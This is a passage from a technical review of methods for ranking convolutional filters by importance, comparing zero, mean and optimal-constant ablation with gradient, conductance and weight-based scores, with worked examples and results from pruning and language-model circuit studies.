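One could instead train the network with dropout, which sets random units to zero during training, so that it learns to work with filters missing. Li and Janson accept that this makes zero a fair replacement. But dropout also encourages the network to spread each function over many units, which makes individual units less informative to study.

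### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson's own proposal is to use the constant that does the least harm. If $M(x)$ is the network's normal prediction and $L$ measures how far another prediction is from it, the constant for component $A$ is

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[L\big(M(x;\,A \leftarrow a),\,M(x)\big)\Big]$$

and the component's score is the average loss that remains when $a^*$ is in place. They derive this from a question: how well could the model have done without this component? The replacement must then carry no information about the input, and any damage that a better replacement would have avoided isn't the component's doing. For the constant filter, $a^*$ is 3 and the score is 0.

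Li and Janson prove that no replacement that is independent of the input gives a lower score than the best constant. Each constant has an average loss. Drawing the replacement at random, for example from another image, gives an average of those losses, which can't be lower than the smallest of them. Zero and the mean are constants too, so neither can score lower than the best one. The mean is the best constant if the network is linear in the component, with a slope that doesn't depend on the component's value, and $L$ is squared distance. Otherwise one has to search for the best constant, which they do by starting from the mean and improving it by gradient descent.

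*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) gives a shortcut for pruning. It approximates the loss as a quadratic function of the unit's output, with slope $g_s$ and curvature $h_s$ on example $s$, where the unit's actual output is $A_s$. The best constant is then

$$c^* = \frac{\sum_s h_s A_s}{\sum_s h_s} - \frac{\sum_s g_s}{\sum_s h_s}$$

This assumes that the curvatures add up to more than zero. If the unit outputs 0 on one example and 4 on another, with curvatures of 1 and 3 and slopes that sum to zero, the best constant is 12/4 = 3, while the plain mean is 2. The constant moves toward the examples where errors raise the loss most. If the curvatures are equal and the slopes sum to zero, the best constant is the plain mean.

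Li and Janson tested optimal ablation on GPT-2-small, a language model, with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". They ablated the model's 156 attention heads and feed-forward blocks one at a time. For matched prompts, they used the same sentences with other names. They measured loss as the divergence of the ablated model's predictions from its normal ones.

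| Replacement | Average loss | Optimal ablation's loss as a share of it (median component) | Rank correlation with matched-prompt scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Value on a random other prompt | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Mean over matched prompts | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Value on the matched prompt | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

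For the typical component, about 89% of the damage from zeroing was avoidable, and Li and Janson attribute that part to spoofing. The proof guarantees that optimal ablation beats the other constants, so the rank correlations are more informative. Nothing guaranteed that optimal ablation would agree best with the matched prompts, which many researchers regard as the most careful replacement. The two methods are close for the median component, but the average loss is more than eight times higher with matched prompts, so they must disagree strongly about a few components.

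They also looked for circuits, small sets of connections that reproduce the model's behaviour when everything else is ablated. With 1,000 of the model's 32,491 connections left intact, the circuits found with optimal ablation had 32% less loss than those found with matched prompts, 62% less than with the mean and 88% less than with random prompts. Circuits that earlier researchers had worked out by hand also came closer to the best circuits under optimal ablation. On the names task, the best circuit of the same size had 29% less loss than the handmade one under optimal ablation, but 84–85% less under the other methods. Li and Janson take this as support for their method, assuming that the handmade circuits contain the parts that matter.

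Another test examined where GPT-2 XL, a larger model, retrieves facts such as the Eiffel Tower's location. The test removed the subject of the sentence, restored five attention layers at a time at the last word, and measured how much of the correct answer's probability came back. When the subject was removed using an optimal constant, the best window recovered 42.6% and a stretch of apparently unimportant layers recovered 1.7%. With random noise, which earlier work had used, the figures were 20.2% and 7.0%. The constant separates the layers more sharply, but that doesn't necessarily make it more accurate.

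Li and Janson list some weaknesses of their own method. If a component always carries strong, exact information, there may be no constant that conveys uncertainty to later layers. A constant tuned for low loss might also activate some other mechanism that the model doesn't normally use for the task, though they consider this unlikely for complex tasks.

Later results are mixed. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, compared circuits found with different replacements. Its main measure is the distance between the circuit's behaviour and the full model's, where 0 is perfect. For GPT-2 on the names task, one gradient-based method scored 0.03 with matched prompts, 0.29 with the mean and 0.30 with optimal constants, while random circuits scored 0.75. The comparison favoured matched prompts, because the benchmark also used them to evaluate the circuits.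 To save computation, it also fitted the constants separately from the search for the circuit, so this wasn't Li and Janson's full method. On a model trained to contain a known circuit, the mean and the optimal constants were slightly better than matched prompts at picking out the true connections, but the optimal constants were again no better than the mean. *MIB* also found optimal ablation too slow for the larger models.

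*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) used optimal ablation to check whether circuits reproduce a model's mistakes as well as its correct answers. Optimal ablation improved the agreement between some circuits and the model on a task about documenting code, but large gaps remained on the names task, so the choice of replacement doesn't seem to explain them.

None of these experiments used convolutional networks. The most similar work on those networks is in pruning, where some methods push a filter's batch normalisation scale to zero during training, leaving the learned offset as a constant in place of the filter's output. The search would take fairly little computation in a convolutional layer, since it needs only one number per filter if every position shares that number.

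### Whether ablation is the standard for other scores

Many researchers treat ablation as the reference that faster scores should match. Ablation measures how the output changes when a filter is removed, whereas a gradient only describes the effect of small changes to the current values. Molchanov and colleagues called the ranking by removal the "oracle". They judged faster criteria for VGG-16 and AlexNet by their rank correlation with it, and a gradient-based estimate correlated best. This reference suits pruning because the user is going to remove filters.

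Some rankings "by accuracy drop" remove filters from a fitted model of the network, not from the network itself. Narendra, Sankaran and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Deep Learning Models using Causal Inference*, ranked the filters of VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10. They reduced each feature map to one number, its overall size, and fitted equations that predict each filter's size from the sizes in the layer before. They included runs with a random 10% of a layer's filters set to zero so that the equations would also reflect the effects of ablation. They then set one filter at a time to zero in the equations and recorded the fall in the equations' accuracy. In the first layer, filters 15, 11 and 20 ranked as the most important and filters 8, 55 and 10 as the least.

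The equations classified 90.2% of images correctly, close to the network's 91%. But similar overall accuracy doesn't establish that removing filter 15 affects both in the same way. For LeNet-5, a much smaller network, the equations scored 83.0% and the network 70.6%, so they didn't match it closely. For the 32-layer ResNet, the equations scored 72.7% and the network 92.4%. A ranking like this needs checking against ablations of the actual network, at least for the top filters.

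Real ablations are also an imperfect standard, because different kinds can give different results. In the GPT-2 experiment, the rank correlation between zeroing and matched prompts was only 0.59. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, also note that switching between zero, mean and random replacement can change which circuit one finds in the same model on the same task. A score that takes little compute may therefore match one kind of ablation but not another.

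Scoring by removal is also unreliable for filters with stand-ins, like the two whisker filters. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) describes experiments on VGG-19 that removed groups of filters with similar weights, up to a quarter of a layer at a time. Removing a group would take out some of the stand-ins as well.

*MIB* found that a gradient approximation sometimes did better than exact ablation, the "oracle" it is meant to approximate. On GPT-2, exact ablation was slightly ahead, with a distance of 0.02 against 0.03 for the approximation. On Qwen-2.5, another language model, it scored 0.49 and the approximation 0.15. On the model with the known circuit, Mueller and colleagues measured how often a true connection ranked above a false one, where guessing gives about 0.5. Exact ablation scored 0.28 and the approximation 0.73. They suggest that exact ablation suffered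 because it takes so much compute that they had to use fewer examples, and because the effect of removing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many. The comparison therefore shows that exact ablation, when limited by the available compute, can be a poor guide to what a model computes, but not that approximations are better in principle.

Pruning involves a separate dispute because people normally retrain the network after removing filters. *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?* (2024) questions whether the loss straight after removal predicts performance after retraining. It sets a low bar for concluding that it does, requiring only a significant rank correlation above 0.2 in the right direction. This dispute matters less for inspection, because retraining produces a different network whose performance shows whether the task can be learned without the filter, not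 whether the original network used it.

Ablation is thus a sound measure of what happens when a particular value replaces a filter's output, and it is better than an estimate for that purpose. When choosing filters to inspect, scoring them with at least two replacement values is worthwhile. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* similarly repeats its main zero-ablation experiments with the mean. A filter that ranks near the top with zero and near the bottom with the mean probably has a nearly constant output, like the filter that always outputs 3, and the images that activate it most are unlikely to have much in common.

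## Scoring filters from weights, activations and gradients

Ablating every filter takes at least one extra run per filter and image, so researchers have devised scores that need less computation. Some use only the filter's weights, some use its outputs, and others use the gradient of the quantity of interest. Not all of these scores estimate the effect of removing a filter, and they can differ for the same filter as much as the results of zero and mean replacement do.

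### Six scores and what they cost

Let $f$ be the quantity of interest, $w_1,\dots,w_n$ the filter's weights, and $z_1,\dots,z_M$ the values in its feature map, one per position. The last two scores in the table also require a baseline, an input that carries no information, such as a black image. $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real image. With a black baseline, the inputs in between are the real image at increasing brightness.

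| Score | Formula | Computation per image |
|---|---|---|
| Weight norm | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i^2$ | None |
| Mean activation | $\frac{1}{M}\sum_m z_m$ | One forward pass |
| Gradient | $\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \frac{\partial f}{\partial z_m}$ | One forward and one backward pass |
| Gradient × activation | $\sum_m z_m\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_m}$ | One forward and one backward pass |
| Internal influence | $\sum_m\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_m}\,d\alpha$ | A forward and a backward pass for each step from baseline to image |
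| Conductance | $\sum_m\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_m}\frac{dz_m}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$ | A forward and a backward pass for each step from baseline to image |

Suppose a filter's feature map has three values, 2, 0 and 1, and the gradients of the cat score at those positions are 0.5, 3 and −1. The mean activation is 1 and the average gradient is 0.83. Most of that gradient comes from the middle position, where the filter detected nothing. Gradient × activation multiplies each value by its own gradient and adds the results, which gives 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the later layers respond linearly, this sum equals the drop in the cat score when the map is set to zero.

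Along the path from the baseline to the real image, each small step changes the filter's output $z_m$ slightly. Multiplying that change by the slope of $f$ with respect to $z_m$ gives a change in $f$, and conductance is the sum of these changes. Internal influence sums only the slopes, so it is Leino and colleagues' averaged gradient with the images along the path as the distribution of interest. Dhamdhere and colleagues, who introduced conductance, write $dz_m/d\alpha$ as a sum over pixels, $\sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\partial z_m/\partial x_i$, where $x$ is the image and $x'$ the baseline. The two are equal by the chain rule.

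The conductances of all the filters in a layer add up to $f(x) - f(x')$ if no connection bypasses the layer. For example, if the cat score rises from 0 on a black image to 4 on a photograph, the conductances in the layer sum to 4. Dhamdhere and colleagues call this property completeness, and none of the other scores has it.

A filter whose output never changes has a conductance of zero. In the made-up cat detector, filter C always outputs 1 and adds 3 to the cat score, so its conductance is 0 but its gradient × activation is 3. In this respect, conductance resembles replacing a filter's output with its mean, and gradient × activation resembles replacing it with zero.

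All the gradient-based scores take much less computation than ablation. Ablating a layer of 512 filters on 5,000 images took 2,565,000 forward passes in the earlier example, or 43 minutes. If a backward pass takes as long as two forward passes, gradient × activation needs the equivalent of 15,000 forward passes, or 15 seconds. Conductance with 50 steps needs the equivalent of 750,000, or 12.5 minutes. The same gradient passes also score every other layer, whereas ablation needs new passes for each one. Dhamdhere and colleagues found their implementation of conductance slow, so they compared it with ablation on only 100 images.

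Four of the six scores depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. In a ReLU network, multiplying a filter's weights and bias by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights on its feature map by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged. But it multiplies the weight norm in the table by 100 and the mean activation by 10, and divides the gradient and internal influence by 10. Gradient × activation and conductance don't change, because the two factors cancel. Real filters rarely differ in scale by this much for no reason, but a ranking by weight norm or activation still partly reflects how scale is divided between layers.

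### Three networks with one unit

Dhamdhere and colleagues illustrate each score's errors with tiny networks that have a single hidden unit, $y$. In the versions below, the baseline is $x = 0$, where the output is 0. The input affects the output only through $y$, so a score for $y$'s contribution should equal the output.

| | $y=2x$, output $\min(y,1)$, at $x=1$ | $y=x$, output $\max(y-1,0)$, at $x=1.1$ | $y=-x$, output $y$, at $x=1$ |
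|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 0.1 | −1 |
| Fall when $y$ is set to zero | 1 | 0.1 | −1 |
| Activation | 2 | 1.1 | −1 |
| Gradient | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient × activation | **0** | **1.1** | −1 |
| Internal influence | 0.5 | 0.09 | **1** |
| Conductance | 1 | 0.1 | −1 |

In the first network, the output stops rising once $y$ reaches 1. At $x = 1$, $y$ is 2, so a small change in $y$ has no effect, the gradient is 0, and gradient × activation is 0 as well. Yet the output depends entirely on $y$. This is called saturation. The path to the baseline includes the stretch where the output still rises. For $\alpha$ below 0.5, the slope is 1 and $y$ grows at a rate of 2, so conductance is 0.5 × 1 × 2 = 1. (The paper prints max(y, 1) for this network, but its numbers fit min.)

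Gradient × activation makes the opposite error on the second network, where the output stays at 0 until $y$ passes 1 and then rises with a slope of 1. It multiplies the whole of $y$ by that slope, including the part below 1 that had no effect. At $y = 1.1$, this overstates the effect by a factor of 11. The error appears only above 1, but Dhamdhere and colleagues use an input slightly below 1, where the slope is 0 and gradient × activation correctly gives 0.

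In the third network, internal influence has the wrong sign as a measure of what $y$ contributed. The slope of the output with respect to $y$ is +1 everywhere, so the average slope is +1, but $y$ decreased, which lowered the output. The average slope correctly describes only how the output would change if $y$ rose.

Conductance matches ablation in all three networks, but only because the baseline input also sets $y$ to zero. Suppose a filter that detects darkness outputs 1 on the black baseline and 0 on a bright photograph, and its output goes straight into the class score with a weight of 1. Its conductance is −1, because brightening the image removed its contribution. Ablation and gradient × activation both give 0, because the feature map is already zero on the photograph. A filter can therefore have a large conductance on an image it doesn't respond to, and replacing the black baseline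 with a white one could change the ranking.

### Two tests that favour different scores

Dhamdhere and colleagues also compared the scores on real networks. For each of 100 ImageNet photographs, they took the ten Inception filters with the highest conductance, ablated them one at a time, and measured the fall in the score of the predicted class. They then calculated the Pearson correlation between the conductances and these falls, and repeated the process for the other scores. They ran a similar comparison on 100 texts with a convolutional network that classifies reviews as positive or negative.

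In their second test, feature selection, they checked whether the top filters carry information about the class. They used four sets of five ImageNet classes, one of dog breeds, one of water vessels and two chosen at random. For each set, they scored the filters on about 30 images per class, trained a simple linear classifier on only the highest-scoring filters, and tested it on about 20 other images per class. With five classes, guessing gives 20% accuracy.

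| Score | Correlation with ablation, Inception | Correlation with ablation, reviews | Accuracy with 5 filters | 10 filters | 20 filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 | 46.5% | 48.5% | 60.5% |
| Internal influence | 0.487 | −0.43 | 48.5% | 62.2% | 72.5% |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 | **68.9%** | **81.6%** | **87.8%** |
| Gradient × activation | **0.92** | **0.99** | 56.9% | 76.0% | 84.4% |

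Gradient × activation agrees best with ablation, and conductance does best at feature selection. With 5 filters, conductance leads by 12 points, which is too large a gap to attribute to chance. With 20 filters it leads by 3.4 points, or about a dozen test images, so this lead is less certain. On the water vessels alone, internal influence was slightly ahead with 15 filters.

The ablation test favours gradient × activation by design, as Dhamdhere and colleagues point out. The test sets one filter to zero, keeps the image and the other filters in its layer fixed, and measures how much the output changes over that long step. Gradient × activation estimates the same change from the slope at one end of the step. Conductance measures a different quantity, because the image fades along its path and all the filters change together. A correlation of 0.79 therefore partly reflects how closely that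 quantity matches the effect of ablation.

Feature selection probably favours conductance because a classifier can only use filters whose outputs differ between images. A filter that always outputs the same value can have a large gradient × activation, but its conductance is zero. This test has its own bias, since it measures the information a filter carries and not whether the network uses it. For example, filter D of the cat detector, the ear detector that the later layers don't use, would do very well as a feature.

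The correlations for Inception are also limited because each uses only the score's own top ten filters. They can't reveal a filter that ablation would rank near the top and the score near the bottom.

Dhamdhere and colleagues made a more direct comparison on the same 100 photographs by removing filters. They removed high-conductance filters until the network changed its answer, which took 3.7 filters on average and 16 at most. Only three photographs needed more than ten. Removing the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed the answer on only 5 photographs. These results show that conductance finds filters that matter jointly, but not that it finds them better than its closest rival, gradient × activation, because they didn't report this count for that method.

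The negative correlation in the review network is a real example of the sign error in the third one-unit network. Internal influence leaves out two factors that conductance includes, one of which is the difference between the input and the baseline. That difference was mostly negative in the review network, so a researcher who ranked its filters by internal influence would have tended to put harmful filters above helpful ones.

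Activation does badly partly because a ReLU output is never negative, so its size can't show whether the filter raises or lowers the class score. In the review network, the effects of removing different filters largely cancelled, which means many filters raised the score and many lowered it. *Towards Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks via Input Resampling* (Lengerich, Konam and colleagues, 2017) scores each filter by the size of the correlation between its activation and the network's output across 50 slightly noisy copies of an image. This method needs no gradients, but a correlation doesn't establish that the filter affects the output. If the noise weakens the whiskers and the ears in a photograph together, filter D's output will correlate with the cat score even though its weight is zero.

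Lengerich and colleagues compared six scores on a VGG-16 trained to detect people. On five test images, they checked whether the image patches corresponding to the top filters included part of a person. For every score, including the plain sum of weights, 91% to 96% of the patches did. The test was too easy to distinguish the scores, and it didn't check whether the network used the filters.

### How well the scores predict removal

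The largest comparison with exhaustive ablation comes from pruning. Molchanov and colleagues derived gradient × activation as an estimate of how much the loss, $C$, changes when one removes a value $h$ from the network. By Taylor's theorem,

$$C(h=0) = C(h) - \frac{\partial C}{\partial h}\,h + \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\partial^2 C}{\partial h^2}\Big|_{\xi}\,h^2$$

where $\xi$ is some value between 0 and $h$. They drop the last term, because it takes more computation and because they expect ReLU networks to keep it small. What remains is the gradient multiplied by the activation. For a whole feature map, they average this product over positions, take the absolute value, and then average over images.

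The absolute value is necessary because the gradient of the loss averages about zero over the training images once training has finished. Optimal Brain Damage, a 1990 pruning method, therefore treats the first-order term as zero and uses the second-order term instead.

Molchanov and colleagues removed every filter, one at a time, and calculated the rank correlation between each score and the absolute change in the loss. They did this for networks retrained to recognise bird species or flowers, and for AlexNet on ImageNet, its original task. The table gives the average correlation within a layer.

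| Network and images | Weight norm | Mean activation | Optimal Brain Damage | Gradient × activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, birds | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.59 | **0.73** |
| VGG-16, flowers | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.21 | **0.60** |
| AlexNet, birds | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.54 | **0.81** |
| AlexNet, flowers | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.64 | **0.77** |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.57 | 0.09 | **0.58** | **0.58** |

Gradient × activation did best on the retrained networks, but on ImageNet it had no real advantage over the weight norm, which requires no images. This matters because people often inspect networks on the task they were first trained for. Accuracy also varies by layer. In the VGG-16 trained on birds, the correlation for gradient × activation was 0.95 in the first layer, 0.54 in the eighth and 0.77 in the last.

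The two measures disagree partly because they average differently. The ablation ranking averages the change in the loss over images and then takes the absolute value, while the gradient score takes the absolute value for each image and then averages. If a filter lowers the loss on half the images and raises it by as much on the other half, the ablation score is 0 but the gradient score is large, even when the gradient estimate is exact for every image.

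Comparing filters from different layers is harder. On the same VGG-16, the correlation for gradient × activation fell from 0.73 within layers to 0.14 across all layers. It returned to 0.73 when Molchanov and colleagues divided each score by the square root of the sum of squared scores in its layer. One likely cause of the drop is that their formula averages over positions, while the effect of removing a map is closer to a sum. At the usual input size, a first-layer map has 50,176 positions and a map in the last convolutional layer has 196, so averaging shrinks first-layer scores 256 times more. Summing over positions, as in the first table above, avoids this problem.

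Dividing by the layer's overall size gives every layer the same total, whether or not the layers matter equally, which is a drawback when picking a single top ten for the whole network. It worked on VGG-16 because every layer contained some filters whose removal did a lot of damage. On ImageNet, the same step lowered the weight norm's correlation from 0.67 to 0.44.

A correlation over all the filters can also hide disagreement at the top. If two scores follow bell curves and have a rank correlation of 0.73 over 512 filters, their top tens share only three or four filters on average. Real scores may agree more closely at the top, since a few filters stood far above the rest in both layers that Molchanov and colleagues plotted.

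### How well the scores agree with each other

If several scores put the same filter at the top, this seems to confirm that the filter is important. It does so only if the scores could have disagreed. Huang, Shao and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Pruning Criteria for Convolutional Neural Network*, compared four pruning criteria that use only a filter's weights:

- the sum of the absolute weights,
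- the square root of the sum of squared weights,
- the distance from the filter to the geometric median of its layer, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all the filters,
- the sum of the distances to all the other filters in the layer.

In most layers, the rank correlations between all four criteria were above 0.9, even though the first two look for filters with small weights and the last two look for filters that resemble the others. In the third layer of VGG-16, all four ranked the same eight filters lowest. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the distribution of trained weights, which is close to a bell curve centred on zero. The geometric median is then also close to zero, so a filter's distance from it is almost the same as the filter's own size. Agreement between the four criteria is therefore little more evidence than the result of one of them alone.

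Even the sum of absolute weights and the square root of the summed squares can rank filters differently across layers of different sizes. Suppose each filter in one layer has 100 weights of size 0.1, and each filter in another has 400 weights of size 0.04. The second layer's filters rank higher by the sum of absolute weights (16 against 10), but the first layer's rank higher by the square root of the summed squares (1 against 0.8).

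Different types of score often disagree, even within a layer. *Blending Pruning Criteria for Convolutional Neural Networks* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2021) compared 12 criteria on VGG-16 and found that one criterion could rate a filter as important while another rated it unnecessary. In the first layer, a gradient-based score for the batch normalisation scale correlated negatively with the other criteria, and more of the criteria disagreed in the middle layers.

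Pruning results don't settle which criterion is right. He et al. pruned a VGG-16 that classified 72.2% of the images in CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) correctly, and then retrained it. Immediately after pruning, accuracy ranged from 1.3% to 16.2%, depending on the criterion. Retraining repaired nearly all the damage under every criterion, bringing accuracy to between 70.4% and 71.5%. The criterion with the highest final accuracy had left the network at 6.9% before retraining.

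Gradient scores can also do worse than weight scores when accuracy is measured before retraining. In a 56-layer ResNet, pruning by the sum of absolute weights left 52.2% accuracy, while two versions of gradient × activation left 15.8% and 39.2%. He and colleagues removed many low-ranked filters at once, so these results are compatible with the good correlations with single removals. They suggest that a score can predict the effect of removing one filter well and still be a poor guide to removing many together.

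He et al. conclude that each criterion captures only part of a filter's importance, and they search for the weighted blend that gives the best accuracy after retraining. On VGG-16, the blend reached 71.7% accuracy, 0.2 percentage points above the best single criterion. A blend is less suitable for inspection because nobody can say what its score measures.

Scores can also be so close together that their order means little. Huang and colleagues give the example of four filters with weight norms of 0.91, 0.92, 0.93 and 0.92. They measure closeness by dividing the variance of a layer's scores by their mean, and report values near zero for gradient × activation and for batch normalisation scales in VGG-16, especially in the deeper layers. But multiplying every score by 10 also multiplies this ratio by 10, without making the filters any easier to tell apart. The low values for gradient × activation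 may therefore partly reflect that its scores are small numbers.

Huang and colleagues tested whether filters with similar scores are equally important. They removed random filters from layers where the scores were close, retrained the network, and repeated this 20 times. Accuracy varied by up to 1.9 points between repeats, and they infer that the criteria may not represent importance. This is weak evidence, since retraining the same pruned network 20 times would also give a range of accuracies.

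### Large weights and important weights

In *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption behind weight norms, that larger weights matter more. They tested single weights, which they call "neurons", rather than filters. They ranked all the weights in a network by size, set each one to zero in turn, and ranked them again by the effect on accuracy. On CIFAR-10, only about 25% of the largest tenth of the weights were also in the tenth whose removal reduced accuracy most. Unrelated rankings would overlap by 10%, so weight size only weakly predicts importance.

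Large weights looked more important when Chen and colleagues altered many of them at once. Adding a small constant to the largest tenth of the weights in an 18-layer ResNet reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 45 points, compared with 6 points for a random tenth. Scaling the weights up or down did even more damage, but it is a less fair test because it changes large weights by larger amounts. They also held groups of weights at zero and retrained the rest of the network. In the ResNets, retraining failed to repair the damage only when the removed weights came from a narrow band around the largest 0.1%.

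The paper lists four limits:

- Zeroing one weight is not the same as removing a filter, so the results concern weight size and not the function of filters.
- In a large network, removing a single weight changes accuracy by about as much as noise does. The overlap figures are therefore most reliable for LeNet, the smallest network tested.
- Removing the largest weights takes away much of the network's capacity, which could explain why retraining fails.
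- The paper reports no estimates of variance or significance tests, and the networks' original accuracy was modest.

The second limit probably makes the overlap look too low. If most weights have no measurable effect on accuracy, their order in the damage ranking is largely random and can't overlap much with any other ranking. For filters, the correlations of 0.17 to 0.57 from exhaustive ablation are better evidence, and they also support the conclusion that weight size is a weak guide to the effect of removal.

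### Correcting the gradient estimate

Since gradient × activation drops the second-order term, one could try putting it back. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, did this for language models. They mostly scored attention heads, the components that move information between words, and replaced each head's output with its value on a different prompt. If $\delta$ is the difference between the new value and the original value $a$, then

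$$f(a+\delta) - f(a) = \nabla f\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta + \text{remainder}$$

The first term is the usual gradient estimate. With zero as the replacement, $\delta$ is $-a$ and the term becomes gradient × activation with its sign reversed. In the second term, $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes. $H$ is far too large to compute in full, but the correction needs only its product with $\delta$. To get this product, one computes the gradient, multiplies it by $\delta$ and differentiates the result, which takes one more backward pass.

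Zhang and Wang also divide the size of the second term by the size of the first to get a reliability score. A score near 0 means the gradient estimate is probably sound, and a score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate.

In GPT-2, the gradient underestimated the effect of a head that detects repeated words. On prompts that require the model to complete a sentence with the right person's name, the head's true effect was 0.765, which ranked it 7th of 144. Its gradient estimate was only 0.174, which ranked it 27th. The correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th, still outside the top ten. The reliability score was 0.230/0.174 = 1.32, far above the threshold of 0.3 that Zhang and Wang use to flag doubtful estimates.

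Over the whole task, the correction raised the overlap with the true top ten from 80% to 90%. On another task, which involved comparing numbers, the gradient estimate's overlap with GPT-2's true top ten was only 52%, and the correction barely changed it. Splitting the replacement into five smaller steps, with a new gradient and correction at each, raised the overlap to 59%.

The correction can also increase the error. On the names task in Pythia-410M, another language model, it raised the average error for the five most important heads from 22% to 47%, because the replacement was too large for a single curve to describe. Using five steps reduced the error to 18%. In tests on the same model, a flagging threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large.

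These results don't carry over directly to image filters. The theory assumes that the output has smooth second derivatives, as it does with the activation functions of many language models. A convolutional network with ReLUs, max pooling and batch normalisation is piecewise linear, so the second derivatives of a class score are zero except at the corners where the pieces meet, and there they don't exist. In the first one-unit network, where the output levels off at 1, the slope and curvature are both 0 at $y = 2$, so the corrected estimate is still 0. If the quantity of interest is a loss or a log-probability, the softmax adds some curvature, but the correction still doesn't account for the corners.

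Taking several steps helps because the later gradients come from beyond the corner. Lowering $y$ from 2 to 0 in five steps of 0.4, with the gradient taken at the start of each, gives slopes of 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1. The estimate is therefore 0.8, and the true effect is 1. For the network with output $\max(y-1,0)$, five steps reduce the estimate from 1.1 to 0.22, which is closer to the true effect of 0.1.

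For convolutional networks, it is usually simpler to shortlist filters by gradient × activation and then ablate them. Ablating 50 filters on 5,000 images takes 255,000 forward passes, or just over 4 minutes at the earlier speed. A shortlist of 50 would have included the GPT-2 head that the gradient ranked 27th. It would miss a saturated filter whose gradient is zero on every image, so it is worth adding the filters with the highest conductance before ablating.

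## Choosing how many filters to keep and checking that the list is stable

People inspect ten filters because that is roughly how many they have time for. Hohman and colleagues note that looking through explanations for more than a handful of images quickly becomes tiresome. But nothing in the network makes ten the right number. Ten filters are 16% of the 64 in VGG-16's first convolutional layer, 2% of the 512 in its last, and 0.2% of the 5,484 that Dhamdhere and colleagues scored in Inception.

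The list may therefore omit some filters that matter. It may also be too long, so that only the filters near the top have real effects and the rest made the list by chance.

### Where to cut the list

One option is to keep filters until they account for a chosen share of the total effect. If $s_{(1)}, s_{(2)}, \dots, s_{(N)}$ are the scores of $N$ filters in descending order of size, the share for the top $k$ is

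$$C(k) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} |s_{(i)}|}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} |s_{(i)}|}$$

Suppose a layer has 64 filters. Removing the top three individually reduces the number of correct answers by 300, 280 and 260, and removing any of the others reduces it by about 10. These scores add up to 1,450, and the top three account for 58% of that. Reaching 80% takes another 32 filters, so the list has 35.

Another option is to cut where the sorted scores drop sharply. In this layer they fall from 260 to 10 after the third filter, so the list has three filters. This rule picks out the filters that stand apart from the rest, while the share rule also accounts for many weak filters whose scores add up. In many layers the scores decline smoothly, so there is no gap to use.

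The share is easiest to interpret for conductance, because of its completeness. Ablation scores don't generally add up to anything meaningful.

A high share can also come from a badly chosen output. In *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, Mishra (2026) scored each attention head in four language models by how much the loss on school mathematics problems rose when the head's output was replaced with its mean. When the loss was measured only on the final answer, a single head held at least 97% of the total importance in two of the models, so a 95% cutoff would have kept only that head. But the models had already written the answer in their reasoning, which left almost no loss to measure. In the two smaller models, pruning by this ranking left accuracy 27.6 and 32.2 points lower than pruning by a ranking based on the reasoning text.

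Testing the top k filters together is more informative, whether by removing them or by removing all the others. Leino and colleagues removed all the others when they built their reduced classifiers from the 4,096 units in VGG-16's first fully connected layer. They kept only the most influential units for a class, set the rest to zero, and checked whether the network still recognised the class. The table gives the recall, the share of the class's images that the network recognised.

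| Class | Full network | Best set of units by influence | Best set of units by activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainsaw | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Bonnet | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Park bench | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Sloth bear | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Pelican | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

The best sets chosen by influence contained less than a quarter of the units. As few as 1% of the units, or about 41, were enough to match the full network. Sets chosen by activation needed at least half the units to match it, and sets with about 1% recognised nothing.

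This is good evidence that influence finds useful units more efficiently than activation. The improvement over the full network is harder to interpret. Leino and colleagues tried many set sizes and chose the ones with the best recall, which favours the reduced classifiers. Removing units that support rival classes could also make the network predict the chosen class too often. Precision, the share of its "pelican" answers that were correct, was 1.0 throughout, but this may not rule out the problem. Even the full VGG-16 had perfect precision, which suggests that the test included few images that were easy to confuse with the class. The result is also for 41 fully connected units, not ten convolutional filters.

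Removing the top k together needs a comparison, because removing any k filters may do some damage. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses a random set of the same size and the same mix of component types, drawn from outside the list. Its measure of necessity is

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without the random set} - \text{accuracy without the top } k}{\text{accuracy of the intact network}}$$

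If accuracy is 80% with all filters, 50% without the top ten and 76% without a random ten, the necessity is (76 − 50)/80 = 0.33. The random ten should come from the same layers as the top ten.

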